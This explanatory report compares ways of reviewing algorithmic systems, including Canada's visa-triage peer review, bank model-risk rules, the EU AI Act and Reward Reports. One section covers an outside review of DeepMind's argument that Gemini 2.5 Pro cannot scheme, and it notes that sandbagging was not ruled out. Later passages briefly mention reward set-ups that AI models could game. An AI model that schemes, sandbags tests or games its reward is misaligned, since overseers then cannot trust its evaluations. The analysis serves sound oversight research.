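*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers praised IRCC for choosing a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, because it was transparent. They also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The review therefore did address part of what the department was optimising, because IRCC had to defend its preference for a model that people could understand.

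The reviewers also looked at how the developers handled the small number of refusals in the data. If officers refuse 10% of applications, a model that predicts approval for everyone is 90% accurate but useless for finding doubtful cases. One remedy is to discard some approvals before training. If the developers keep one approval in nine, refusals make up half the training data. An applicant with a 10% chance of refusal may then get a score near 50%, unless the developers correct for the change. Amsterdam's welfare model had a similar mismatch between its training data and ordinary applicants.

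Das and colleagues don't mention any discussion of whether officers' past refusals were sound data for training the model. As in Amsterdam, the model could have learned any past bias against some nationalities. The system refuses nobody, which limits the direct harm, but applicants from those countries might get fewer automatic approvals and wait longer.

Many of the applicants' complaints were about waiting. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and studied the roughly 5% that were specifically about these visas. People described urgent job offers and parents who might not arrive before a baby was born. IRCC's impact assessment had rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Reddit users are not a representative sample, but their posts suggest an obvious metric, the waiting time for each group of applicants. IRCC's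 *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the department assessed the eligibility of routine applications 87% faster with the system, but that figure doesn't show how waiting times changed for other applicants.

In both cases, IRCC chose reviewers from other federal bodies, which the directive allows. It did the same for a system that sorts applications to extend a visit; IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Visitor Record Applications* names Shared Services Canada as the reviewer. Such reviewers are independent of the project but not of the government, and an immigration lawyer or a former applicant might have been quicker to ask about waiting times. The guide recommends involving affected groups where possible but doesn't require it.

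### Whether the process examines the objective

The American hospital risk score is a useful test case for Canada's peer review. Checking its cost predictions for bias would have revealed little wrong, so a reviewer would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Reviewers following the Canadian guide can question whether a model's training target matches what the department wants to achieve. They must check that the model is appropriate for its intended use, and they can report serious doubts about its validity as a major issue. Since 2023 the questionnaire has also included a question about why the department wants to automate a decision. But neither the guide nor the questionnaire contains a specific instruction for reviewers to compare the target with the department's goal.

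The guide also gives the "use of different metrics" as an example of a minor issue. In context, this probably means extra measurements that would be good practice but wouldn't change the conclusion. The example is still unfortunate, because the hospital score's main fault was its target, and Amsterdam's results depended on the choice of metric. A reviewer who follows it literally could list the most important problem under minor issues.

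It would help to add a short item to the checklist where departments state what the model predicts, what they would predict if they could measure anything, and for which groups the two are likely to differ. Reviewers could then challenge those answers.

### Reviewing early or late

Canada's guide recommends allowing one to three months for a review and scheduling it just before launch, so that reviewers can assess the actual system. Departments must consult lawyers from the concept stage and complete their first impact assessment when design begins, but no outside expert has to see the plans at that point.

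By the time a late review begins, the team has collected data, trained a model and probably promised results to its managers. A reviewer who objects to the target is asking the team to repeat much of that work. The technical work can be minor, as it was for the hospital score, but commitments can be harder to undo. Amsterdam's Participation Council found this when it objected more than two years into the project.

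However, early reviewers can examine only a plan. Nobody could have learned from Amsterdam's design documents that the bias would change direction in the pilot. Developers may also depart from the plan, or make a programming error that doesn't appear in any description of the system.

Early reviewers can question the target and record the fairness measure and its limit before anyone knows the results, and late reviewers can then test the finished system against those choices. Choosing the measure in advance, as in a Seldonian test, stops a team from picking the most favourable one afterwards. Canada could add an early review cheaply by sending the first impact assessment to one expert.

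### Four other arrangements

*Who will validate my model?* (2021), from BBVA AI Factory, the data science unit of the Spanish bank BBVA, describes a method that begins at the project's first idea. Bank regulators and the European Union have their own requirements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of a leading AI model.

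| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they see | When | Power over launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, levels II–IV | Experts chosen by the department | Documents, and the model where possible | Shortly before launch | Advice only |
| BBVA AI Factory | At least two colleagues | Documents and meetings with the team | From first idea to monitoring | A project needs a favourable review at each stage |
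| US banks (2011 guidance) | Staff independent of the model's developers and users | The model, its data and its results | Before use and regularly afterwards | Banks should let them restrict a model's use |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider, with regulators able to inspect | Technical documentation | Before sale, with later updates | Regulators can order a system off the market |
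| Google DeepMind safety case | Six outside specialists | Mostly public documents | After the model's release | None |

BBVA's method is the only one of the five that requires reviewers to discuss the objective before developers build anything. If the hospital score's developers had held such a discussion, a reviewer could have asked why they planned to predict cost. BBVA also requires meetings at the end of the data, modelling and validation stages, and at the start of monitoring. After each favourable review, the team writes a one-page record of the conclusions.

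Colleagues may not ask such questions, though, because people with the same training and employer often share assumptions. In 2021, the AI Factory was trying the method on three pilot projects and was still planning its guidelines for detecting bias. It did not report whether the reviews had improved the projects.

### What banks add to a review

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to criticise a model and influential enough to get it changed. These reviewers assess whether the model's theory and data make sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. The agencies also warned that a sound model can cause harm when used for the wrong purpose, which fits the case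 of the hospital score.

Banks can compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, which many government systems can't do. If a bank's model predicts that 3% of 10,000 loans will default, the bank expects about 300 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 17 if borrowers default independently. If 360 default, the model was almost certainly too optimistic, or a recession has made many borrowers default together. IRCC can compare its visa model only with officers' decisions, which may be wrong. Even a bank can't observe whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

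Giving reviewers the power to reject a model doesn't guarantee a good review. In January 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan was exceeding its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The unit introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimate, which brought it within the limit. The bank's independent reviewers had the authority to refuse the model but approved it. The unit went on to lose more than $6 billion. The bank's own investigation later found that the unit had pressed the reviewers to hurry, and that a spreadsheet divided changes in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made every change look half as large.

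### What Europe requires developers to write down

The EU AI Act addresses the objective more directly than Canada's guide does. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, requires providers to record "what the system is designed to optimise for". They must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate and how they tested for discriminatory effects. The Act's high-risk uses include evaluating eligibility for public benefits and helping to examine visa applications.

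However, most providers of such systems assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation and act against a system that breaks the rules, but no independent expert has to read the documentation before launch, so a provider could openly document a poor objective and still start selling the system.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and visas, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. There is therefore no record yet of how well Annex IV works in practice.

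### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

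Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the case. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end. They looked for ways each part of the argument could be false.

For the first part, the reviewers pointed to human errors that caused enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of badly deployed code. The CrowdStrike example is a good objection to DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss falls below the $1 billion financial threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm.

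For the second part, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

In the case, DeepMind also didn't define severe harm, specify which tools the model would have, or say whether "internal deployment" meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a launch or had published it purely as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a launch decision, which may be unfair if the case was only research. The review could not have delayed the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use.

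The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind might have been able to supply, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could cause harm. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for this information. They could also have asked for confidential evidence, which the public version of a safety case may leave out for good reasons.

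### Reward Reports

In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, which would give reviewers a clearer account of a system's objective. A Reward Report, designed mainly for reinforcement learning, records what the developers want the system to achieve, which rewards and metrics they chose, and how these could go wrong. It also describes who is affected and how the system was evaluated. The developers update it whenever they change the design or learn something from the system's use, so readers can follow how the objective has changed.

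The report separately lists metrics that developers watch but do not optimise. If OpenAI had written such a report for its April 2025 ChatGPT update, a reviewer could have seen that user ratings were used both in the reward and in the test for approving the launch. The company would then have had to find another measure of whether the answers were good, or explain why it had none.

A Reward Report contains only what its authors know. Anthropic could not have listed the error that exposed its models' reasoning to the reward code, because the company had not noticed it. The proposal also gives no reviewer the power to demand changes. A Reward Report would work best attached to an existing process, such as Canada's, whose reviewers already ask about optimisation.

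### Whether review improves outcomes

No study appears to compare similar AI systems with and without review and measure which ones treat people better. The available evidence mostly covers whether institutions follow the process. In IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), the department told Parliament that nobody had ever found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score for compliance. A department could achieve this and still publish a review that contains no error rates. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how institutions carry out the assessments.

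Individual cases give some evidence that reviewers find problems. IRCC changed its monitoring plan before launching the work-permit system, and Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps in a published argument. It is much harder to show that either review prevented harm. Even if IRCC published the errors found in its random checks, isolating the effect of its review would require a comparable system that nobody reviewed.

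Academic peer review, which inspired BBVA's method, has been better tested. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment in which they inserted nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Short training courses made little difference.

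If every error were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, two reviewers would have about a 49% chance of catching a given error, and six would have an 87% chance. This suggests that Canada's minimum of one reviewer for a high-impact system is low. But adding reviewers helps much less if they tend to miss the same problems, as people in the health industry did with predicting cost.

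A government could run a similar experiment on AI reviews. It could give experts the documents for systems with known faults, such as a misleading target or an error in the reward code, and count how many of the faults they find. It could also randomly give some experts an early look at the design, a Reward Report or access to the model, to learn which of these helps most before requiring it for real systems.
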